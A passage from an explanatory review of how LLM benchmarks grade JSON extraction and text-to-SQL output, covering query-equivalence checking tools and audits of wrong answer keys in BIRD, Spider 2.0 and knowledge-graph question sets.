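A larger test, *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), had similar results. It had 22 open models turn 995 short business messages, such as sick notes and IT support requests, into JSON. GPT-4o generated the messages from finished records, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tried five ways of asking for JSON, and the table shows three, with totals for all the models combined. The first and last columns of figures count whole answers, and the two in between count individual errors.

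| How the schema was used | Fully right | Wrong or extra values | Missing fields or values | No usable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| In the prompt and enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |
| Enforced but not in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |

Enforcing the schema almost eliminated unusable answers, but the number of fully correct records fell slightly. These totals combine opposite effects on different models. Phi-3 3.8B, a small model, often failed to write usable JSON without enforcement and did best with it. DeepSeek-R1 14B could already write JSON, and its correct records fell from 433 to 364 with enforcement. GPT-4o also did worse, with errors in 555 records instead of 473. DeepSeek-R1 may have done worse because it normally writes out its reasoning first, which a decoder that allows only JSON would prevent, but that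 wouldn't explain the result for GPT-4o.

The last row shows why the schema should be in the prompt even if a program enforces it. The schema describes the fields, for example by giving the format of a date. Without these descriptions in the prompt, the model has to infer what belongs in each field from the tokens it is allowed to write.

Tenckhoff and colleagues found that wrong values were the main problem for nearly every model that could write JSON at all. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, each got about 52% of the records fully right. Some of the other records may still be usable, because a record counts as fully right only if it matches the gold record, and fields such as the description of an IT problem can be worded in many ways.

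### What ExtractBench's 4.6% counts

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure in this literature, an overall pass rate of 4.6%. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had to fill in large schemas from 35 PDF documents. The pass rate may make the models look less accurate than they were.

The 4.6% is 844 correct fields out of 18,516. Ferguson and colleagues get that total by counting every field of the schema once for each document and model. If an output is missing or invalid, all its fields count as wrong.

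| Documents | Fields in the schema | Valid outputs | Fields right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 12 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The financial reports contain 84% of all the fields, and none of the models wrote a valid record for any of these reports. Without them, the pass rate is 28.0%. If every document had the same weight, it would be about 25%.

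Many of the invalid outputs were also close to valid. Of the 103 failures, 31 were due to a forbidden comma after the last item of a list or object, and 20 of those were in financial reports. If a grader had removed the commas and found half the fields in those 20 reports correct, the overall pass rate would have been about 24%. Another 20 failures happened because Claude's interface did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. Both kinds of failure are a problem for a company that needs the data, but neither shows whether the models understood the documents.

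Ferguson and colleagues put the accuracy of the valid outputs at 72.9%. But those 107 outputs should contain 1,874 schema fields, and 844 correct fields would be 45% of that, so the researchers must have counted differently, perhaps by leaving some fields out. They also warn that the valid outputs tend to come from the easier documents. In the sports results, a whole list of athletes can fail because of its structure even if most of its values are right, so the 12.5% accuracy doesn't mean that seven out of eight values were wrong.

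Enforcing the schema lowered the overall share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers don't support every schema. All of them rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid records when it was only part of the prompt. Where the providers accepted the schema, the results were mixed. GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers, and GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on the same papers.

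Most models can write a valid record with five fields, but in early 2026 they often couldn't write one with hundreds of fields or a hundred list entries. It was therefore still worthwhile to check the form of long outputs.

### Results from the second half of 2026

A second benchmark called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July and tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. It scores individual values and ignores the order of records in a list. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote each record in a single call with the schema enforced. Its F1 was 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages, 27.9% on those of more than fifty, and 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows.

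Most of the missing values were missing because the models stopped early and left out whole rows, not because they misread the values. A list that ends after 50 of 1,000 rows is still valid JSON if its brackets are closed, and ordinary schemas don't specify how many rows a document contains. Coding agents, which can go back to the document and run programs on it, did better. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% on the long documents.

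In November, researchers at the same company, LlamaIndex, published a harder test, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote programs that generate realistic documents together with their gold answers, and made the tasks harder until few systems could solve them perfectly. The test has 100 documents with about 144,000 values. They report average F1 and the share of documents from which a system extracts every value correctly.

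| System | Average F1 | Documents entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max | 92.7% | 56% |
| Gemini CLI with Hydrogen | 80.3% | 46% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.8% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra got more values right on average, but Opus 5.5 completed two more documents without an error. That difference is too small to rank them, especially as each system had only one attempt.

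Errors tend to cluster. One set of 22 documents, with about 5,500 values each, requires the reader to apply rules stated elsewhere in the text. Even with 99.9% of the values right, a system whose errors were spread at random would complete almost none of these documents. Opus 5.5 completed eight of them, and its average F1 was 97.5%, so its errors must have been concentrated in the other 14.

One of these documents, a fund's list of holdings followed by several amendments, shows how this happens. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. The third amendment is a restatement, and it gives the value of one holding as 164,865. A system that misses the note instead copies 181,170 from the original table, a number that has the right type and appears in the document. The same mistake makes 308 of the record's 3,986 values wrong, which lowers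 recall by less than eight points.

These percentages don't apply to everyday documents, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult ones. LlamaExtract is also their company's product. Each system had up to three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, the share of documents that Opus 5.5 got entirely right falls from 61% to 51%.

Zhang and colleagues built the test because many systems now score above 95% on the main measures of older extraction benchmarks. Average value scores are therefore becoming less useful for comparing the best systems, as schema checks did earlier. The share of documents without any error also better reflects the cost to a company that has to correct every faulty record by hand.

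## When do two different queries pass as the same?

A grading program usually runs a query on one database and compares only the results, so a wrong query passes if it happens to return the right rows there. When grading an extracted JSON record, the program compares the record itself with the gold record.

Suppose a firm keeps this table, `staff`, and someone asks in how many cities the firm has staff:

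| name | city |
|---|---|
| Paul | Leipzig |
| Anna | Dresden |
| Mia | Hamburg |

The gold query counts each city once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT city) FROM staff;
```

The model leaves out a word:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(city) FROM staff;
```

The gold query counts distinct cities, while the model's query counts every row that has a city. Both return 3 on a table of three people who work in different cities. If the firm hires Tom in Leipzig, where one of them already works, the gold query still returns 3, but the model's query returns 4.

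Such coincidences are common in real benchmarks. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) examined 21 systems on Spider. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries gave the gold result on Spider's own database but not on others, and 11.0% did on the hardest questions. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) examined one model's answers to the 1,534 development questions in BIRD, a newer collection with larger databases. It found 180 queries that passed on BIRD's databases although they were not equivalent to the gold query. For example, one gold query added up the amounts for each id and kept the totals above 100,000, while the model's query selected single amounts above 100,000. The two would have given different results if the database had contained an id with two amounts of 60,000.

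### Why no program can settle every case

*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) calls two queries equivalent if they return the same results on every valid database with the given structure. A program that tried these databases one by one would eventually find any difference, but if the queries were equivalent it would never stop, because there are infinitely many databases to try.

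A program could instead reason about the queries themselves, but none can succeed in every case. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. A database is a finite structure, and for any such statement one can write an SQL query that returns a row if the database makes the statement true and nothing otherwise. No database makes the statement true exactly when this query is equivalent to one that never returns a row. A program that decided equivalence for all queries would therefore solve the problem Trakhtenbrot proved unsolvable.

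This result rules out a method that works for all queries, but many practical queries are simple enough for a program to decide whether they are equivalent. Graders use approximations for the rest.

### Rewriting queries into a common form

A program can use algebraic rules to rewrite both queries in a standard form and then compare the results. Suppose the first query has the condition `age > 34 AND city = 'Leipzig'` and the second has `city = 'Leipzig' AND NOT age <= 34`. They become identical after one rule rewrites `NOT age <= 34` as `age > 34` and another sorts the conditions. If the second query has `age >= 35` instead, the program needs a further rule that applies only to whole numbers.

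If every rule is valid, queries with the same standard form are equivalent. The typical error is a false fail, because some rule is always missing. Spider's part-by-part comparison, which ignores the order of the parts, is a simple version of this approach. It rejects a query that asks for `MAX(transcript_date)` if the gold query sorts the dates and takes the first. Zhong and colleagues estimate that, even with some of its faults repaired, the comparison wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

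More ambitious programs translate both queries into algebraic expressions and try to prove the expressions equal for all databases. These programs support fewer SQL features, and some proofs take too long. In an example by Chen and colleagues, one query finds the players for whom there is no higher rating, and another finds the players whose rating equals the maximum. Existing tools couldn't prove the two equivalent within six minutes.

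These queries, which Chen and colleagues treat as equivalent, are equivalent only if every player has a rating. In SQL, a comparison with a missing value is never true. For a player without a rating, the first query therefore finds no higher rating and returns the player, while the second query leaves the player out.

### Testing on several databases

Test-suite accuracy, the measure that Zhong and colleagues introduced, keeps execution match but runs it on many databases. The difficulty is choosing databases that will expose wrong queries nobody has seen yet. Zhong and colleagues do this with neighbours, which are copies of the gold query with one small change. Suppose the gold query is:

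```sql
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%';
```

The gold query's neighbours include queries with `age > 34`, with `age >= 33`, and without the condition on the name. A database can separate the gold query from the first only if it contains an Alice who is 34, and from the second only if it contains an Alice who is 33.

A program creates 1,000 databases for each database structure. It fills them with random values, values from the gold query, and close variants of those values, such as 35 if the query contains 34. It keeps a database only if the gold query and a slightly altered version of it return different results there, and no earlier database told those two queries apart. The model's query must match the gold query's results on every database kept, an average of 42. Running all of Spider's gold queries this way takes 75 minutes on one processor, instead of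 1.2 minutes.

Spider's original databases failed to distinguish about 5% of the neighbours from the gold query. The 1,000 random databases missed less than 1%, and most of those neighbours were truly equivalent to the gold query. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 model queries that the test suites accepted but the part-by-part comparison rejected, and all 100 were right. With a sample of that size, up to about 3% of such queries could still be wrong.

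Random data rarely contain exact coincidences. If the gold query asks for dogs younger than the average age and the model's query includes dogs of exactly the average age, only a dog of that age reveals the mistake. A test suite built around the gold query can also miss a fault in a query written very differently. Chen and colleagues give an example with players' ratings:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
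| Abby | 8.2 |
| Burnie | 8.2 |
| Chen | 6.0 |

The gold query finds everyone for whom no higher rating exists, so it returns Abby and Burnie. The model's query sorts the ratings and takes the first, so it returns only one of the two people. No single small change turns one query into the other, and random ratings are rarely tied.

Their own program, ParSEval, creates data for each step of a query. For a filter, it makes rows that satisfy the condition and rows that don't. For a join, which combines rows from two tables, it makes rows with and without a partner. It also varies the number of duplicates and the sizes of groups.

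### Searching for a counterexample

Instead of hoping that prepared data will separate two queries, a program can search for data that do. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, use bounded verification, which limits the search to databases with at most K rows per table. Two queries are equivalent up to K if

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every database D whose tables have at most K rows

Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the method with a table R that has a column `id`, and these two queries:

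```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

With K = 1, the search works as follows:

1. The program gives R a single row whose id is an unknown whole number x.
2. It turns the first query into a formula: if x > 1, the result is a row containing x, and if x ≤ 1, the result is empty.
3. It does the same for the second query, with 2 in place of 1.
4. It adds the claim that the two results differ.
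5. It passes the combined formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

The solver finds x = 2, so the counterexample is a table with one row whose id is 2. On this table, the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing. No other value works, because both queries return nothing if x is 1 or less and return x if it is 3 or more.

SpotIt then runs both queries on this table in SQLite, a database program, to confirm that the results differ. This check is necessary because the formulas only approximate some SQL operations. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed, depending on the text-to-SQL system.

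If no values make the formula true, the queries are equivalent for tables with one row, so SpotIt tries two rows, then three, up to five. The example with the cities needs two rows, because the two counts are always the same with one person in the table. With two people in Leipzig, they are 2 and 1. In tests, SpotIt found many more counterexamples with a limit of two rows than with a limit of one, but raising the limit beyond three added hardly any.

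Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on BIRD. By hand, they identified 979 model queries that were not equivalent to the gold query, and then counted how many of them each tool caught within six minutes per query:

| Tool | Approach | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | algebraic proof | 27.9% |
| VeriEQL | bounded verification | 46.2% |
| Test suites by Zhong and colleagues | random databases | 76.3% |
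| ParSEval | databases built from the query's steps | 91.0% |

The two verification tools did badly mainly because they didn't support many of the SQL features in these queries. VeriEQL, for example, could handle fewer than 1% of the queries that convert one data type into another. SpotIt extends VeriEQL to support dates, text operations and such conversions, so it could probably handle a larger share. ParSEval and the test suites also had an advantage over normal grading because they generated data from the model's query as well as the gold query.

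### What SpotIt found on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the answers of ten text-to-SQL systems to 1,533 BIRD questions. They ran SpotIt on the queries that had passed BIRD's own test, and tried each counterexample on the other systems' queries too. It took less than four seconds on average to find one. The table shows five of the systems:

| System | BIRD's test | SpotIt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
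| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1 → 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | 2 → 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | 3 → 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | 4 → 2 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% | 51.0% | 10 → 10 |

Klopfenstein and colleagues say in their introduction that accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points, though their full results give a slightly wider range of 10.2 to 14.3. The systems lost between 15% and 21% of their previously accepted queries. Chen and colleagues, using a different method and another model, found 180 such queries, or 12% of BIRD's questions, which is close to SpotIt's figures. The changes in rank are less impressive than they look, since the top five systems scored within about two points of each other on BIRD's own test.

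### Which query is wrong?

A counterexample proves that two queries differ, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. One BIRD question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The values `-` and `+-` count as normal. The model's query excludes both, but the gold query has this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQLite treats the text `'+-'` as false when it stands alone as a condition, so the gold query excludes only patients whose value is `-`. The gold query and the model's query both return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's database. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, whose value is `+-`, where the gold query returns that patient's birthday and the model's query correctly returns nothing. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this gold query.

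In cases like this, the stricter test makes the grading worse. BIRD's own test accepts the correct query by coincidence, while SpotIt rejects it because it doesn't match a faulty gold query.

Other questions are ambiguous. One asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and later diagnosed with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. The first query counts patients and the second counts their examinations, but both return 2 on BIRD's data. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings, since the number of examinations could show the hospital's workload. Counting each patient once seems better, because the question asks about patients.

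They examined 50 of the counterexamples for CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL, the system that had ranked first. The model's query was the main problem in 26%, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and faulty gold queries caused most of the rest. If the sample is representative, wrong model queries account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points this system lost, though with only 50 cases the true figure could be from about 2 to 5.5 points.

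### What the search leaves out

SpotIt can also miss wrong queries. If the gold query asks for departments with more than five employees and the model's query asks for those with more than six, both return nothing on tables of up to five rows, so a SpotIt search limited to that size reports no difference. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that a finite search, even with a solver, can't guarantee that two queries match on all databases.

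When SpotIt doesn't support a query or runs out of time, the query still passes. This affects a small share of BIRD questions, since SpotIt could translate between 94% and 97% of the pairs it received, but a much larger share of Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark. GPT-5 passed the ordinary test on 57 of 135 Spider 2.0 questions, and SpotIt found counterexamples for eight of the passing queries. It could translate only about half of the pairs, so it may have missed others. Just over half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which can rank rows, for example. SpotIt also doesn't support recursive queries, and it can be wrong about sorting when values are missing.

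A grader can miss some differences on every database because of how it compares results. SpotIt follows BIRD in ignoring duplicate rows, so `SELECT age` and `SELECT DISTINCT age` always pass as the same. Renggli and colleagues object that this treats both queries as equally good whatever the question asks. A newer version of ParSEval (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets users compare results with or without duplicates.

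### Databases that could not exist

A solver may also produce a counterexample with data that would never occur in practice. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football team's average speed of build-up play. The model's query uses `AVG`, which skips missing values, while the gold query divides the sum by the number of rows. If one speed is 60 and another is missing, the results are 60 and 30. But no speed is missing in the real data, so Tremante and colleagues consider this counterexample trivial.

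Their tool, SpotIt+, first looks for regularities in the benchmark's database, such as a column's range, a fixed list of allowed values, or a column with no missing values, and then allows only counterexamples that satisfy them. But some regularities are accidental. In BIRD's financial database, the lowest average income of a district is 8,110. One question asks for districts where it exceeds 8,000 but is no more than 9,000, and the gold query wrongly includes 8,000. If SpotIt+ treated 8,110 as the minimum, it couldn't find this difference. A language model therefore reviews each regularity and removes or loosens those that seem accidental. Of 6,264 regularities, 1,916 remained.

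With these restrictions, the ten systems scored 6.1 to 8.8 points lower than on BIRD's own test. The restrictions account for only part of the change from the 2025 results. When Tremante and colleagues ran the search without them, scores dropped by 8.7 to 12.5 points, which was still less than in the 2025 results.

The choice of restrictions depends on how people will use the query. A query that fails only when a value is missing is harmless on a finished dataset, but it may fail later in a database that people are still filling in. The same kind of search can also help before grading. *VeriPIE* (2026), a text-to-SQL system, uses SpotIt+ when choosing among several queries a model has written for one question.

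### The same problem in SPARQL

The SPARQL scores in LLM-KG-Bench have the same weakness, since they too compare only results. Coincidences are most likely on its smallest graphs, which have only 29 triples. SPARQL adds some opportunities of its own. These two patterns differ by one character:

```sparql
:anna :manages ?person .
:anna :manages+ ?person .
```

The plus sign lets the second pattern follow the link more than once, so it also finds people whom Anna manages indirectly. In the small graph from the beginning, Anna manages Paul and Paul manages nobody, so both patterns return `:paul`. If we add the triple `:paul :manages :mia`, only the second pattern also returns `:mia`.

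Zhong and colleagues suggest that test suites could work for knowledge graphs too. A SPARQL query's neighbours could differ from it by a property, a reversed triple, or an extra plus sign. Meyer and colleagues could then run the queries in their stored logs on additional graphs. Realistic graphs might be harder to generate than realistic tables, because RDF allows a graph to state that a city manages a person. The generator would need extra rules, for example in SHACL.

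Equivalence is undecidable for SPARQL as a whole, but decidable for queries with only triple patterns. In 1977, Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin described a method for database queries that works for these if duplicates don't matter. The program replaces each variable in one query with a made-up name, which turns the query into a small graph, and then runs the other query on that graph.

For the question of whom Anna manages, the gold query becomes a graph with one triple:

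```turtle
:anna :manages :x .
```

The gold query returns `:x` on this graph. The wrong query from the first section, which looked for everyone who works in Leipzig, returns nothing, so the two are not equivalent. If the other query does return `:x`, its results include all those of the gold query on every graph, which is called containment. The program then swaps the roles of the two queries and repeats the test. If both tests succeed, the queries are equivalent on every graph. This test does not work for queries that count results, exclude some of them, or contain optional parts, and many realistic questions need at least one of these.

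## What happens when the answer key is wrong?

An automatic grader repeats every error in its gold answers. Suppose the firm with staff in Leipzig, Dresden and Hamburg hires Tom in Leipzig, and the annotator who wrote the gold query for the number of cities forgot `DISTINCT`. The gold query returns 4 instead of 3, so the grader fails a model that counts the cities correctly and passes one that makes the annotator's mistake. Running the queries on more databases doesn't help, because the same faulty query produces the expected result for each database. SpotIt's counterexamples exposed wrong gold queries in BIRD only because people then read the queries and decided which one was wrong.

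Such errors can also put the systems in the wrong order. If a share e of the gold answers is wrong, a system's score is

score = (1 − e) × a + e × r

where a is its accuracy on the items with a correct key, and r is how often it repeats the annotator's mistake on the others. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong. A system with an accuracy of 90% that repeats 5% of the mistakes scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. A system with an accuracy of 80% that repeats 60% of them scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 and ranks higher.

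### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, measured how common these errors are in two benchmarks. BIRD Mini-Dev is an official selection from BIRD with 498 different questions. Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider's successor, has 547 questions about much larger databases, but its makers had published gold queries for only 121, so the audit covers those. It had three stages:

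1. SAR-Agent, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, examined each question and its gold query. It ran its own queries on the database and wrote a report on the errors it found.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. The researchers looked for the same errors in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the 161 faulty items that the company Arcwise had reported in 2024.

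One BIRD question asks what percentage of the game cards without a power value are available in French. The agent counted 31,053 such cards and found a French translation for 14,892, or 48%. The gold query returns 13% because it joins the cards to a table of translations and then counts rows instead of cards. If one card has French, German and Italian translations and another has only a German one, the joined table has four rows, one of them French, so the query returns 25% instead of 50%.

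The agent flagged 274 BIRD items, and the researchers confirmed 228 of them (83%), including 138 of Arcwise's 161. Adding Arcwise's other 23 gives 251. The final total was 263 (52.8%), so the search for similar errors must have found another 12. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the researchers confirmed 70 of the 79 flagged items and found six more, for a total of 76 out of 121 (62.8%). The agent cost $0.44 per BIRD item and $1.11 per Spider item, not counting the experts' time.

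Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. An item can have more than one.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD, of 263 | Spider, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | swapped longitude and latitude | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | school districts counted as schools | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator misunderstood the subject | K-12 read as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
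| The question is ambiguous | an unstated output format | 78 | 18 |

The swapped coordinates come from a question about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database function takes longitude first, but the gold query gives latitude first, so it searches in north-western Ukraine.

The error about school districts affects several questions about a database of California schools. A column called `rtype` separates schools from districts, but the benchmark's description of the database calls this column "unuseful", and the gold queries don't use it.

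Another question about these schools asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its hint equates those grades with K-12, which also includes kindergarten, and the gold query ranks the schools by K-12 enrollment.

Seven Spider questions have gold queries that remove quotation marks from the results. The questions don't mention this formatting, so a model that leaves the marks in place fails.

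### What the 52.8% includes

The definition of an error is broad. A model that follows the false K-12 hint will get the expected result, so the grader may still treat it fairly. Ambiguous questions also count as errors, although their gold queries can follow a reasonable reading. Excluding the 78 ambiguous BIRD items, at least 185 of the 498 items (37%) have some other fault, as do at least 58 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items (48%).

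The error rate is also higher than the share of wrong verdicts. In a separate sample of 100 BIRD questions, the researchers corrected 48 items. The best system had scored 73% before the corrections, so it must have matched the original key on at least 21 of those 48.

On the other hand, the audit may have missed errors, because nobody systematically reviewed all the items that the agent had passed. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* describes later work by the same four researchers, in which a human expert and o3 both reviewed BIRD's training questions. The model was right about 90.6% of the errors it reported, but it found only 24.5% of those the humans had flagged. By comparison, SAR-Agent found 86% of Arcwise's errors, though the datasets and procedures differ. An AI reviewer can give experts a good list of suspicious items, but its failure to flag an item is weak evidence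 that the item is correct.

The later review found at least one error in 61.1% of about 2,500 training items, and a wrong gold query in 52.1%. Training with these queries rewards a model for repeating the mistakes, so the errors affect the models as well as their scores. When the researchers trained Qwen3-235B on the corrected questions instead of the originals, its accuracy was 16% higher on a corrected version of Mini-Dev, 12% higher on Spider2-SQLite and 14% higher on Spider2-Snow. The Spider gains are better evidence, because the same researchers had corrected both the training data and the Mini-Dev key, so the model could have scored higher on Mini-Dev by learning their conventions.

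### What corrections do to a ranking

Jin and colleagues drew their sample of 100 from the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. They corrected 48 items, changing 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. They also added database rows for six items where a wrong query would still have returned the right result. For a question about the slowest lap in a race, they added an 11-minute lap. The database stores the times as text, and in text order "11" comes before "2", so a query that doesn't convert the times now returns the wrong driver.

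They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected samples. In another test, they corrected only the gold queries and left the questions and hints unchanged, which isolates the effect of the answer key. The table gives the scores of seven systems, with their ranks in brackets.

| System | Original | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
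| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 75% (3) | 81% (1) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |

The average score of all 16 systems was 62.4% on the original sample, 70.4% with corrected gold queries, and 70.5% with everything corrected. Nearly all of the average gain came from correcting the gold queries. Correcting the questions and hints affected the systems' ranking more than their average score. GSR, for example, ranked third when only the gold queries were corrected and thirteenth after the full correction.

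CHESS gained points on 12 items where the researchers had corrected only the gold query. In 11 of them, its query from the original test already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. SFT CodeS-15B had also left it out in two of those five, so it lost the two points it had earned by repeating the annotator's mistake. Most of SFT CodeS-15B's other losses came from items where the researchers had changed the question or hint as well as the query.

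Jin and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the 100 questions represent the full set fairly well. The rankings on the uncorrected and corrected samples had a correlation of only 0.32, though with 16 systems this is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

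The small sample also exaggerates the changes in rank. After the corrections, the systems in eighth to thirteenth place all scored between 68% and 70%, a difference of only two questions. GSR fell nine places although its score rose by two points. The change for CHESS is much harder to attribute to chance. It gained 26 correct answers and lost seven, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries if gains and losses were equally likely. Three of the seven losses seem to be on items whose question, hint and gold query had not changed, which suggests that scores can vary by a few points between runs even without corrections.

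The ten systems that ran on GPT-4o gained about 11 points on average, and the six that ran on smaller open models gained about three. Four of those six included models trained specifically for SQL. These models may have learned the annotators' habits from training data with the same kinds of errors. The correction process could also have favored general models like GPT-4o, because the researchers revised the items in up to three rounds to reach agreement with the o3-based agent. The audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the original ranking is a poor guide to which system writes the best queries.

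### Corrected releases

The makers of both benchmarks had already tried to correct them. According to BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the team checked the whole development set in September 2023 and "fixed all errors that we found", which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. The later audits found errors that this check had missed.

Jin and colleagues audited the first version of Mini-Dev, which BIRD's team revised in July 2025, so the 52.8% doesn't describe the current questions. In November 2025, BIRD (2025) released a new development set after five PhD researchers had led a review of every item. In the release notes, the team thanks Arcwise and other users for their reports, calls ambiguity "an inherent feature of natural language", and announces a version of the test in which models can ask what a question means. *BIRD Obfuscation*,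 a dataset built from BIRD, gives a rough idea of how much the official releases changed. Its makers removed 2,739 of 10,164 questions after comparing them with the new development set and a filtered training set.

The new release may not have solved the problem of unstated output formats. The question in its sample item lists four facts to report about a school, including whether it is a charter school and which grades it serves. The gold query returns ten columns, including the number of free meals and the total enrolment. A model that returned only the four requested facts would fail an exact comparison of results.

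The Spider 2.0 team rewrote many of the benchmark's questions on 13 July 2025 to remove ambiguities. The rewrite changed 71 of the 121 questions with public gold queries, but Jin and colleagues found that it lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8%. It also introduced new errors in six items. One rewritten question defines the percentage of motorcyclists killed as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100% if a collision kills two people.

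A larger update followed on 29 October 2025, after the version that the audit covers. The change log of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* lists a repair of the evaluation software and new scores for the affected systems. Jin and colleagues report that the gold queries changed on the same day. By May 2026, the best system on XLANG Lab's leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 90.31%. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the update removed most of the errors that make right answers fail or the best systems have learned to match the key even where it is wrong. The second explanation is possible because the team had published gold answers for developers to test their own systems.

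Comparisons with human performance also depend on the answer key. Thinking Machines reports that its model ReViSQL-K2.6 scored 92.97% on a version of Mini-Dev with corrected gold queries, when it chose the most common result among 16 attempts. The company says this exceeds the human score of 92.96%. But that human score was already on BIRD's leaderboard in 2024, before these corrections, so it was measured against a different key.

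### Question sets for knowledge graphs

Knowledge graph benchmarks have similar problems. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 items from 16 sets of questions about knowledge graphs. Two annotators reviewed each item and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper reports that they judged 57% of the answers correct on average across the sets, though the figures in its table average about 56%.

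The two most widely used sets were less accurate than average. In WebQSP, 52 of 100 sampled items were correct, and in CWQ, which builds on WebQSP, 148 of 300 were. About 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 tested systems on one or both. In LC-QuAD, whose second version supplied questions for some of the SPARQL tests described earlier, only 38% of sampled items were correct. This figure and most of the others come from samples of 60, so each could be off by about 12 points.

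Some answer keys contain plain errors. WebQSP gives 1984, the year of Michael Jordan's debut, as the year he returned to the NBA, which was 1995. QALD-9-Plus names Chelsea Clinton as the spouse of Bill Clinton's daughter. Other answers were once correct but are now out of date.

Incomplete keys lower the scores of models that give correct answers missing from the key. For one question, about which animals support the British coat of arms, the key lists only the lion. A model that correctly answers with the lion and the unicorn has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, while a model that answers with only the lion scores 1.

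Zhang and colleagues define a fault broadly, as the BIRD audit does. They include unclear questions among the reasons for the low figures, and some of their judgements are debatable. For instance, they object to "pungency" as the only accepted answer to what Scoville units measure, because "spiciness" would also do. Some faults matter less when a benchmark grades queries by running them. If the graph lacks the unicorn, the gold query and a correct query from the model both return only the lion, and the model passes.

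### Generating questions with a checked key

Zhang and colleagues propose writing the question, answer and query together and keeping only items on which the answer and the query result agree. Their program, KGQAGen, works as follows:

1. It picks a topic from a list of important Wikipedia articles and collects about 15 neighbouring entities, with the triples that link them, from Wikidata.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these triples support a question that requires at least two steps. If they don't, it names the entities about which the program should fetch more triples.
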